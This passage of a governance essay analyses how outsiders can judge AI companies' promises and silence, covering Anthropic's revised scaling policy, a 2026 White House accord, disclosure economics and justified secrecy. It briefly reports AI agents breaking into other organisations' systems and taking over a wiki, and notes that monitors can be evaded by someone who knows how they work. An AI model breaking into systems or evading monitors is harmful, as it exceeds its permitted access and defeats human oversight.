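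In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund are more favourable, although their first reaction was negative too. They point out that the pledge had always been conditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a later version widened this to cover a competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But the exception was in a footnote, many readers took the pledge to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

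Williams and Freund defend the change by arguing that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and offer other measures. They prefer the third option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow.

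This is a good argument for telling people about a change, but a less persuasive one for making the change in February 2026. Anthropic could have waited to see whether a competitor met the published condition, which by its own account had not happened. Using the earlier exception would also have obliged it to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Dropping the pledge did not remove the temptation that worries Williams and Freund, because under version 3.0 Anthropic may still justify going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' models pose similar risks. It must then acknowledge that the overall risk is high and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. These requirements are an improvement, but Anthropic still makes the judgment itself.

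Anthropic's policy did constrain the company in part, so the opposite charge, that a promise revised when it begins to bind was never a constraint, goes too far. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, emphasised how much effort it had taken to build the safeguards that the earlier versions required at the current level. Anthropic built those safeguards and kept them. The anger at the revision also shows that breaking the promise damaged Anthropic's reputation, so the promise was more than empty talk.

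The charge is much stronger against the pledge to pause, which the company revised before anyone could see whether it would hold. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to get free. A pledge to pause was useful to outsiders for the same reason. They were supposed to be able to use it to predict what Anthropic would do when stopping was expensive and its rivals had not stopped, and after February 2026 they no longer could.

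A company that changes its promises in public deserves more trust than one that quietly ignores them, because openness is evidence of integrity. But openness doesn't show that the company will keep its next promise under pressure. An observer can reasonably continue to believe Anthropic's promises when they are easy to keep, such as publishing a report on time, while discounting those that would require it to give up a competitive advantage.

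### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, senior executives of six companies joined President Trump at the White House to sign a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI.

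It describes four layers of control. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets them out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it might hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
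- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". As National Law Review explains, it creates no regulatory requirements, penalties or certification system, and it assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies. The signatories did not name the auditors or settle what they must test. A company could hire a sympathetic auditor, define the work narrowly and still say it had complied. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

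The accord's wording would make it hard to enforce even if someone had the power to do so. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, is an analysis by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The negotiator says a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that such a sentence was false. The companies used "will" only when they committed to meet regularly about standards.

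The negotiator is slightly too hard on the text. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes another sentence, in which the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A company that refused to have any external auditor would clearly be breaking that promise. But the promise has no deadline, so a company that hasn't appointed an auditor can say it still will.

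Signing also did little to distinguish one company from another. Amodei had called two weeks earlier for the industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg had rejected the idea, yet both signed. NPR reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously committed to them. A careless company would have been nearly as likely to sign as a careful one, especially with the President asking, so by Bayes' rule signing is only weak evidence of care. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

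The accord may become more useful later. The signatories accepted in principle that a company should not be the only judge of its own controls, and they wrote that turning the four steps into law might make sense. An executive who later refuses every outside auditor will have to explain why they signed. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told NPR that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement, and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Force's task as coordinating federal policy and reporting within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Neither task would give the Force power to make a company keep its commitments.

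### What makes a promise informative

A promise is informative to the extent that careless companies would avoid making it or would be caught breaking it. That requires precision, a cost for breaking the promise, and a way to detect a breach, and a promise without any one of them is worth much less. Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a promise and lose L if caught, and the chance of being caught is q. A company that cares only about its own interests will keep the promise if

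q × L > G.

Suppose breaking a promise would save a company $1 billion and getting caught would cost it $3 billion. The company then has a financial reason to keep the promise only if the chance of getting caught is above one in three. Vague wording keeps that chance near zero even if outsiders can see everything the company does, because they cannot show that what they see is a breach. Secrecy also keeps it near zero, even when the promise is precise. And if breaking the promise would help the company stay ahead in a race between companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, damage to its reputation may be too small a loss to deter it.

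A penalty also makes the promise a signal in Spence's sense. A manufacturer of reliable machines can offer a long warranty cheaply because few will break, while a manufacturer of bad ones would often have to pay for repairs. Similarly, a developer that expects to keep a promise loses little by attaching a heavy penalty to it. But even a careful developer may refuse such a penalty if it cannot foresee what keeping the promise will involve. This was part of Anthropic's difficulty when it concluded that listing specific safeguards for models that did not yet exist was "overly rigid".

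To make commitments more precise and breaches easier to detect, Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it, and that companies publish an account of what they did, perhaps six months after signing. They would also tailor commitments to the kind of company making them, since a company that builds no models has little reason to promise to protect model weights. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, welcomed the September pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators employee-level access, but asked companies to disclose how they fund these evaluators and on what terms. An evaluator that depends on the company for its income has a reason to overlook a breach. Nguyen also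 wanted Congress to authorise a body that could enforce standards, because a legal duty can carry a penalty that a company cannot later remove.

Whether outsiders can tell if Anthropic has broken one of its current promises can depend heavily on the wording. In version 3.0 it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and outsiders can easily tell if one is late. It also promised to delay development, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. An outsider would have to know what Anthropic's executives believed about competitors' unreleased models to tell whether it had broken that promise.

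A developer may not know which safeguards a model will need in two years, but it can be exact about procedure. It can name the organisation that will examine the safeguards and the date by which that organisation will publish its findings, and it can agree not to release the model until then.

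## When silence is a warning sign

Outsiders can check a company's promise against what it later does, but they have nothing to check if the company declines to answer a question. Steps 5 and 6 of the argument imply that outsiders can still learn something from silence, because a company with sound practices usually has reason to reveal those practices. In 1981 two economists derived the much stronger claim that, under certain conditions, every company except the very worst will disclose what it knows, so outsiders should treat silence as the worst possible news. AI companies do not fully meet those conditions, but later economic models show how much silence still reveals when one of the conditions fails.

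### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven".

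The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose that AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each company knows its score and can prove it for free, and that each wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible. If every company kept quiet, outsiders would assume that each scored the average, 50. Any company above 50 would then gain by proving its score. Once those companies have disclosed, the silent ones lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so the companies above 25 disclose too. The average among the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after three more rounds it is below 1. Only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing its score. Economists call this unravelling.

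This works even if the companies don't act in turn. Suppose every company with a score above some threshold t discloses. The silent companies then average t/2. A company just below t is assumed to score t/2 but could prove that it scores nearly t, so it will disclose too. This is true of every threshold above 0, so the only stable threshold is 0. The even spread of scores simplifies the arithmetic, but the argument also holds for other spreads because the average score of any varied group is lower than its best member's score.

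Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to tell the buyer everything. The same policy applies to vague statements, so if the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer should infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. If a developer reports only that its model passed an internal threshold, readers likewise have reason to infer that it did not pass by much.

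Unravelling does not require competition. Grossman chose a seller with no rivals and no hope of repeat business, who has the most to gain by misleading people, and found that the seller would still disclose. A ban on lying was enough to bring this about, even without a law requiring disclosure.

But silence is a reliable warning sign only under demanding conditions. Disclosure must be free, and outsiders must be able to verify it. They must also know that the company has the information and draw the right inference from its silence, and the company must expect them to do so. Grossman illustrated the first two conditions with a doctor, who can easily state which medical school he attended and how many malpractice suits he faces, but cannot explain his contribution to the study of ulcers without giving the patient years of medical training. If he instead says that he is the best ulcer doctor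 in the world, nobody can check it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one reported. This version may be closer to how people read a developer's safety report, which can run to hundreds of pages. If a company highlights its five best results, a reader who stops there should expect the rest to be worse, even though the company has not concealed them in the ordinary sense.

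### When disclosure has a cost

Most companies do not disclose everything, so economists looked for the condition that fails. Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983 that disclosure has a cost. As Zhu explains in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, competitors, shareholders or employees might use the information in a way that harms the company. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or good news that is not good enough to justify the cost.

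Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simple form of the model. Let the cost be c points, meaning that a company would accept being thought c points less safe in order to avoid it. A company discloses only if its score is at least c points above what outsiders assume about silent companies. At the threshold T, it is indifferent:

T − c = average score of the companies below T.

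With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If disclosure costs 10 points, companies below 20 stay silent and average 10. If it costs 30, companies below 60 stay silent and average 30, though those above 50 are safer than the industry average. If it costs 50 or more, nobody discloses and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

Silence is therefore a stronger warning sign when a company could easily have disclosed the information. Publishing the names of ethics board members takes little effort or risk, while a full account of how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a rival. Smith cites a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers on conference calls sometimes refused to answer questions that asked for sums of money, locations or times. The researchers attributed the refusals to an unwillingness to reveal proprietary information.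 If they were right, even a flat refusal to answer a precise question can have a commercial explanation.

Disclosure can help or hurt competitors, depending on the news. Smith distinguishes good news about one company alone, such as progress on its own technology, from good news about the whole market, such as strong demand for a common product. The first kind may discourage rivals, so the company has two reasons to announce it. The second kind attracts them, so the company has a reason to keep quiet. AI safety results can be either kind. Evidence that one developer's model is unusually reliable may win customers from the others, but if it also shows that a new training method works, the others will try that method too.

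The basic model assumes that disclosure costs every company the same, whether its news is good or bad. Smith notes that people often criticise this assumption, and it is probably wrong for AI companies. A company's lawyers worry more about publishing a record of failures than a record of successes, because injured parties can use the failures in court. Companies with poor practices therefore have more reason to stay silent, and a company that cites legal risk as its reason for silence gives outsiders some grounds for concern.

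Smith's argument also helps explain why an industry might remain secretive even if many of its members have good news. If outsiders judge correctly on average, disclosure does not raise their average estimate of the companies. It only raises their estimates of the better companies and lowers those of the worse ones, and the companies that disclose also bear the cost of doing so. Companies that don't yet know their own results would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing them. Society may prefer disclosure, because competitors and the public can benefit from what a company reveals.

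### When a company may have nothing to disclose

Verrecchia's explanation does not cover information that would cost nothing to reveal. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as annual earnings forecasts, which would move the share price if released but would not change the company's future earnings. In the model that economists took from this paper, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so those with bad news can pass as having no news.

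Let p be the chance that a company has nothing it can disclose, and suppose that this chance is the same whatever the company's true score. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Companies that have evidence of a score above some threshold t will disclose it. The silent companies are of two sorts:

- A share p of all companies have nothing to disclose. Their true scores average 1/2.
- A share (1 − p)t have evidence of a score below t and withhold it. Their scores average t/2.

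The average score of all silent companies is therefore

[p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t].

A company exactly at the threshold gets the same treatment whether it speaks or not, so this average must equal t. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

p + (1 − p)t² = 2pt + 2(1 − p)t²,

which simplifies to t² = p(1 − t)². Taking square roots gives t = √p × (1 − t), and so

t = √p / (1 + √p).

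This number is both the threshold for disclosure and the average score of the silent companies. If p is 25%, then √p is 0.5 and t is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so the silent companies' average score is 33 out of 100. If p is 4%, the average is 17. If p is 0, it is 0, which is the original unravelling result. The formula also makes it easy to work out how many companies stay silent and how likely a silent company is to be better than average.

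| Chance that a company has nothing to disclose | Average score of silent companies | Share of companies that stay silent | Chance that a silent company scores above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 5% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 25% |
| 64% | 44 | 80% | 40% |

Even a small chance of an innocent explanation makes silence much more common. If one company in 25 has nothing to disclose, one in five stays silent, because four times as many companies withhold poor results by passing as one of them. But silence is still a bad sign. However many companies have nothing to disclose, the silent ones average less than 50 as long as some companies have evidence and can choose to withhold it.

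The strong conclusion of the argument required that companies with poor practices refuse more often than companies with sound ones. In Dye's model, the size of the difference depends on p. Here a score above 50 counts as sound and a score below 50 as poor. When p is 25%, a quarter of the sound companies and three quarters of the poor ones are silent, a ratio of three to one. When p is 4%, the figures are 4% and 36%, a ratio of nine to one. An observer who began with even odds that a company was sound should lower the estimate to 25% in the first case and to 10% in the second. Silence is far from proof of poor practices in either case, but it justifies a much larger change in the estimate than a company's claim to have good intentions could.

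Smith adds that p can also include companies that have the information but no credible way to convey it, and companies whose managers do not care what the market thinks, because the same mathematics applies. A developer under a government secrecy order would count towards p, and so would one whose founder is indifferent to public opinion.

The value of p can also fall over time. On the day a company releases a model, it may still be writing up its tests, but a month later that explanation is much less likely. If p fell from 25% to 4% in that time, the score that outsiders should infer from continued silence would fall from 33 to 17. Outsiders therefore have reason to judge a safety report more harshly the later it is, and a missing one more harshly still.

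### Whether people are sceptical enough

All of these models assume that outsiders draw the correct inference from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender has private information and chooses whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acts. The researchers also asked both players what they believed about each other, to tell whether a receiver who acted generously towards a silent sender thought the hidden information was good or had some other motive.

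The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the process did not unravel completely. How much each sender withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. The receivers acted in line with their beliefs, but many of them believed that the withheld information was better than it was, which gave senders good reason to withhold it.

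Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who judge AI companies mostly lack such feedback too. When a developer declines to publish a test result, outsiders seldom learn it later, so they have few chances to find out how bad withheld results tend to be.

Film studios provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they refuse to, which is called a cold opening. The film business nearly meets the conditions for unravelling. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* points out that a critics' screening costs thousands of dollars, while the median production budget in the sample was $35 million. Studios also know roughly how good their films are, because they almost always show them to test audiences first. If filmgoers reasoned correctly, studios should withhold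 only the very worst films.

The draft covers about 890 films released in the United States between 2000 and mid-2006. Studios withheld about 7% of them from critics before release. Critics later gave the withheld films an average score of 25 out of 100, compared with 48 for the whole sample. None of the withheld films scored above 55, so a filmgoer who treated the lack of reviews as a warning would have been right nearly every time.

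Many filmgoers apparently did not treat silence as a warning. In the published version of their study, which covers 1,303 films, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that cold openings, in which a film is withheld from critics before release, were associated with 10% to 30% more domestic box-office revenue. They also found a pattern of disappointment among fans. In the draft, people who had seen a withheld film rated it 0.4 points out of 10 lower than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance, as one would expect if they had bought tickets expecting a better film.

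The revenue figure is a correlation. Studios do not choose at random which films to withhold, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that selection may play a role. Withheld films were more often horror or suspense, for example. The regressions in the draft controlled for genre, budget and the fame of the stars, but a studio may know other things about which films will sell without good reviews. The fans' disappointment is harder to explain by selection. The draft also reports no gain in foreign markets or DVD sales, which fits the idea that the advantage depended on filmgoers not having seen reviews yet.

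The draft estimates how many steps of this reasoning filmgoers followed. A person who takes no steps assumes that withheld films are average. With further steps, the person considers why the studio withheld a film and lowers their estimate of its quality. Complete unravelling requires many steps, but the best fit for filmgoers was between one and two. Studios could have profited by withholding far more films at this level of scepticism, but they behaved as though filmgoers were much more sophisticated. Unlike the studios, senders in the laboratory judged their audience accurately.

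Readers who assume that silent companies are average give them too much credit, which makes silence worthwhile for more companies. In the earlier example, companies have scores from 0 to 100, disclosure is free and there are no innocent reasons for silence. If a quarter of outsiders assume that a silent company is average while the rest infer correctly, companies with scores below 20 will stay silent. Their true average is 10, but outsiders' estimates of them average 20, because 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20. If half of outsiders assume that silent companies are average, the threshold rises to 33.

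### How far AI companies meet the conditions

The risks of disclosure depend on what an AI company discloses. Writing a safety report costs little compared with training the model, so the main downside of most reports is what they reveal to competitors, attackers and litigants. Even that risk seems modest for many items, including the security practices that some signatories of the White House commitments described in public. But publishing some details of dangerous capabilities could hurt people outside the company.

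Outsiders often cannot observe the cost of disclosure, which makes the model harder to use. DeepMind plainly knew who was on its ethics board and had only to give the names, so disclosure looked nearly free. With p and c both near 0, an observer in 2017 would have inferred that the board was worth little. If Hodson's account of a legally binding agreement is right, that inference was badly wrong, presumably because secrecy was valuable to DeepMind or Google in a way outsiders could not see. A cost of 30 points would have kept a better-than-average company silent.

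Credibility is the condition that AI companies meet least well. Smith assumes in his models that every disclosure is true, and suggests that an auditor or the threat of litigation might ensure this. But the company that trains an AI model usually also chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. A careless company has no need to stay silent if it can publish a flattering report that nobody can check, and a careful company gains less by publishing because readers may discount its report too. Silence is then weaker evidence that a company is careless. Even an honest company cannot prove a score for the risk that a system might escape human control, because nobody has a settled method of measuring that risk. It can prove narrower claims, such as that it ran a named test on a certain date and let an outside group see the transcripts.

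Whether outsiders know that a company has the information also varies by subject. They can be fairly sure that a developer knows who sits on its board and whether it tested a model before release. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, everybody could see that the report was missing. But before the news came out that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, outsiders could not interpret the company's silence because they did not know there had been an incident. In Dye's model, p is close to 1 for any particular incident that outsiders have no reason to suspect, and the pressure to disclose almost disappears. Unravelling therefore works best for information that outsiders know to ask for, and gives them little protection against failures they have not heard of.

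For silence to be a warning sign, companies must also care what outsiders conclude, and outsiders must agree on what counts as good news. Moviegoers and studios broadly agree about which films are good, but a test showing that a model can find flaws in software is good news to an investor and may alarm a hospital that runs the software. A developer might publish that result to impress the investor, so disclosing an ability does not show that it is equally open about failures. A company that withholds the result may be trying to avoid alarming the public or alerting a rival, and these motives have different implications for its safety.

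Companies sometimes reveal bad news that the simple models predict they will hide. Smith reports that these models cannot explain how often managers issue unfavourable forecasts, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear a lawsuit if they delay. The models leave out such motives because they assume that managers care only about the short-term share price. Either motive could explain why OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face break-in. The victim had already disclosed the attack, so silence would not have kept it secret. Disclosing a failure that nobody else had discovered would be better evidence of openness.

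The conditions support step 5 for information that a company could reveal with little effort or harm to itself, that is easy to check, and that is known to exist. A refusal to share such information can reasonably lower an outsider's opinion by a large amount. The reduction should be smaller for details with real commercial or security value, and when nobody suspects an incident, outsiders have no refusal to interpret. The evidence on readers also suggests that an AI company may correctly expect much of its audience to read nothing into its silence, even where that silence is a bad sign.

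### Companies that avoid testing

In Dye's model, having nothing to disclose is bad luck, but a company can also bring it about deliberately. It could decline to test a model for a dangerous ability and then say truthfully that it has no evidence that the model is dangerous. If outsiders accept this as an innocent explanation, they reward the company for not testing.

Reputation alone gives a company little reason to do this if it can test in secret. Suppose again that p is 25%, so that outsiders assign silent companies a score of 33. A company that tests in secret can disclose any score above 33 and keep quiet about the rest. It has a two-thirds chance of a score it wants to publish, averaging 67, and a one-third chance of falling back on 33. On average, outsiders will put it at about 56, which is 22 points higher than if it had never tested.

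If outsiders can see that the test took place, however, the company can no longer pass as one with nothing to disclose, and unravelling will reveal a bad score even if it says nothing. Before the test, it expects outsiders to credit it with a score of 50 on average, the same score they would assume for an untested company if they saw nothing suspicious in its failure to test. Even a small cost of testing would then be enough to make the company choose not to test.

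A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model may have to delay a release, pay for stronger safeguards or explain in court why it went ahead. Anthropic has said that its old Responsible Scaling Policy discouraged it from concluding that a model had reached a higher level. A company under similar rules could avoid these obligations by not collecting the evidence in the first place.

The unravelling argument also applies when a company deliberately stays ignorant by not running a test. Companies usually have some idea of how a test will turn out. Those that expect good results will want to run it where others can see, so those that decline will, on average, expect worse results. Once outsiders notice this, companies with middling expectations have a reason to test too. Not testing is the strongest evidence that a company expected bad results when the test is cheap, well established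 and routinely run by competitors. It is weak evidence when the test is expensive or nobody agrees on how to do it, as with tests for loss of control, because a careful company might not have run it either.

Trustworthiness requires competence as well as honesty. If a developer says it has no results because it released a model without running a standard test for a serious danger, it may be telling the truth, but it has still shown a lack of care.

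Outsiders can make it harder for a company to use ignorance as an excuse by asking precise questions. If they only ask for safety information in general, a company with bad results can stay silent and look the same as a company with no results. A reporter or regulator can instead ask whether the company ran a particular test before it released a particular model. If the company says yes, they will ask for the result. If it says no, it admits that it didn't run the test, and an employee or a document may later contradict it. The company can still refuse to answer, but it would be hard to find an innocent explanation, since a yes or no would reveal no trade secret and take almost no effort.

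## Legitimate secrecy and how to tell it from evasion

A company has few honest reasons for refusing to say whether it ran a particular test, but it can have good reasons for refusing other requests. A developer that published everything would not be trustworthy, because it would release instructions for building weapons, copies of its models and its customers' private conversations. Under step 6 of the argument, a refusal therefore counts against a company only when the company has no good reason for it. The usual reasons are dangerous information, the security of model weights, trade secrets, users' privacy and legal exposure. Each justifies withholding some information, but a company can also use any of them as an excuse to withhold more.

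### Bostrom on openness

Nick Bostrom, who had told The Guardian that DeepMind's silence about its ethics board was defensible, soon afterwards published a more general analysis of secrecy, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. The paper distinguishes openness about code, scientific methods, data, safety techniques, models' capabilities, and goals and governance. A developer can be more open about some of these than others.

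Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term, because software costs little to copy and openness would let more people benefit from it. He worried about the later period when developers come close to building AI far more capable than people. He judged openness in that period by its effect on two problems: how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend (the control problem), and how to get the people who control those systems to use them for the common good (the political problem).

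His main objection to publishing code and methods was that it would let rivals catch up. Suppose the leading developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test the controls for it. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only one month ahead, it must skip the work or let a rival overtake it, and the rival may be less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for them all to agree not to.

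Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, and Elon Musk gave this as one of his reasons for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom thought that many independent powers could make global coordination harder. Openness also lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom suggested that developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback on capabilities. Outsiders would then be most useful in correcting over-optimism about safety.

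His conclusions therefore depend on what a company would be disclosing. Openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else, and openness about values, goals and governance is "generally welcome". Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also speed up the race. The case for secrecy is strongest for code and scientific methods in the final stages of development. By this standard, DeepMind should probably have named its board members, whatever Bostrom told The Guardian. (He thanks all three of DeepMind's founders for comments on the paper.)

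Bostrom called his analysis tentative, and it rests on reasoning about incentives, not on data. Secrecy gives the leading developer extra time, but the public benefits only if that developer would spend the time on safety. Outsiders cannot judge whether it would unless they know something about its safety work and who makes its decisions. A company that uses Bostrom's argument to justify keeping its methods secret therefore has more reason to be open about its safety practices and governance.

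### Dangerous information and GPT-2

A developer that tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen may end up with usable instructions. It may also discover unpatched flaws in widely used software, or a prompt that gets past its own safeguards. Publishing these could cause the harm the testers hoped to prevent, so the developer should withhold the instructions and the details of the method. It can still tell the public that the test took place, who ran it, and how it responded to the result.

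In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs of text, but did not release it in full because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said that OpenAI was withholding the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model. The company released a much smaller version and a technical paper, admitted that it was not sure its decision to withhold the rest was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

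OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was controversial. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that AI research could make sustainable progress only if researchers considered how people might misuse released models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI was wrong.

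*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The first version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came nine months after the first. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Cornell University, for example, examined how easily machine-generated disinformation fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use the model.

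OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". It saw people discussing misuse on public forums, but they showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups would have been much harder to observe. The finding doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to wait, because the danger may have been small from the start, or the delay may have given people time to prepare.

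Secrecy could also work only for a limited time, because others could build similar models. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided against publishing his version after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published theirs. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the results. The danger of releasing information is a weaker reason for secrecy once the information is available elsewhere, so a company that gives this reason should say when it will reconsider, as OpenAI did.

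### Model weights

A company cannot take back a model's weights once someone else has a copy. Whoever has them can run the model without the company's monitoring and may be able to train away its safeguards. Even a company that plans to release the weights may want to choose when. In 2022 Stability AI let the public use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

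The need to protect weights also justifies secrecy about some of the defences around them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment practices from safeguards. Alignment practices shape how a model tends to behave, and describing them generally doesn't expose specific weaknesses. Safeguards, such as monitors, catch violations by a hostile user or a misaligned model, and someone who knows exactly how a monitor works may be able to evade it.

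But a company can usually say whether it has a security measure without helping a thief, just as a bank can say it has an alarm without publishing the wiring diagram. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), outsiders can't tell whether leading developers have practices such as access controls and insider threat detection. Guarding the weights also doesn't require a company to refuse outside testing, because evaluators can use a model through a secure interface, as some of OpenAI's partners did with GPT-2.

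### Trade secrets and the GPT-4 report

Developers spend heavily on finding better ways to train models, and they would have less reason to if they had to share their discoveries with competitors. Bostrom's argument about AI races adds a public-interest reason to let them keep these secrets. Together these reasons can justify withholding a model's design, its training method and the company's plans for future products.

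Commercial sensitivity is often a reason for a company to disclose less, or to disclose later, rather than to disclose nothing. Charnock and colleagues consider the share of a developer's computing power that goes to models used inside the company. That figure could help outsiders track how fast AI is automating AI research, but it could also reveal strategy and push rivals to speed up. They suggest publishing a rough summary and giving exact figures to regulators or outside specialists in confidence. For information about an unreleased model, a short delay before publication may be enough.

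OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for omitting further details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become an important reason in future, as models became capable of more harm.

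The two reasons explain some of the omissions better than others. A rival could use details of the architecture and training method to catch up, which is a commercial reason for withholding them and, on Bostrom's view, possibly a safety reason too. The two reasons are much less convincing for the training data, about which OpenAI said almost nothing except that it included public and licensed material. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that the 98-page paper disclosed "nothing" about the contents of the training set. According to Bommasani and colleagues, outsiders need information about training data partly to find out whether it contains child sexual abuse material and whether copyright owners consented to its use. OpenAI could have answered such questions without publishing the dataset. Because it gave the same two reasons for every omission, readers could not tell which applied to the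 data, or whether OpenAI had another, unstated reason.

The report was more open about the model's failings. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 still made up facts and made reasoning errors, and it described at length the risks it foresaw and what it had done about them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the report with setting a precedent for presenting test results, safety disclosures and limitations together. OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The plan was sensible, but OpenAI named neither the third parties nor a date, so outsiders could not easily check whether it kept its word.

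### Users' privacy and legal exposure

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so a company should not publish those conversations. Removing names may not be enough, because the details of a long conversation can identify someone. Suppose researchers ask how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to users who mention suicide. Privacy justifies withholding the conversations, but the company can still publish the rate and explain its method. It can also let an evaluator check a sample of the conversations on the company's own computers.

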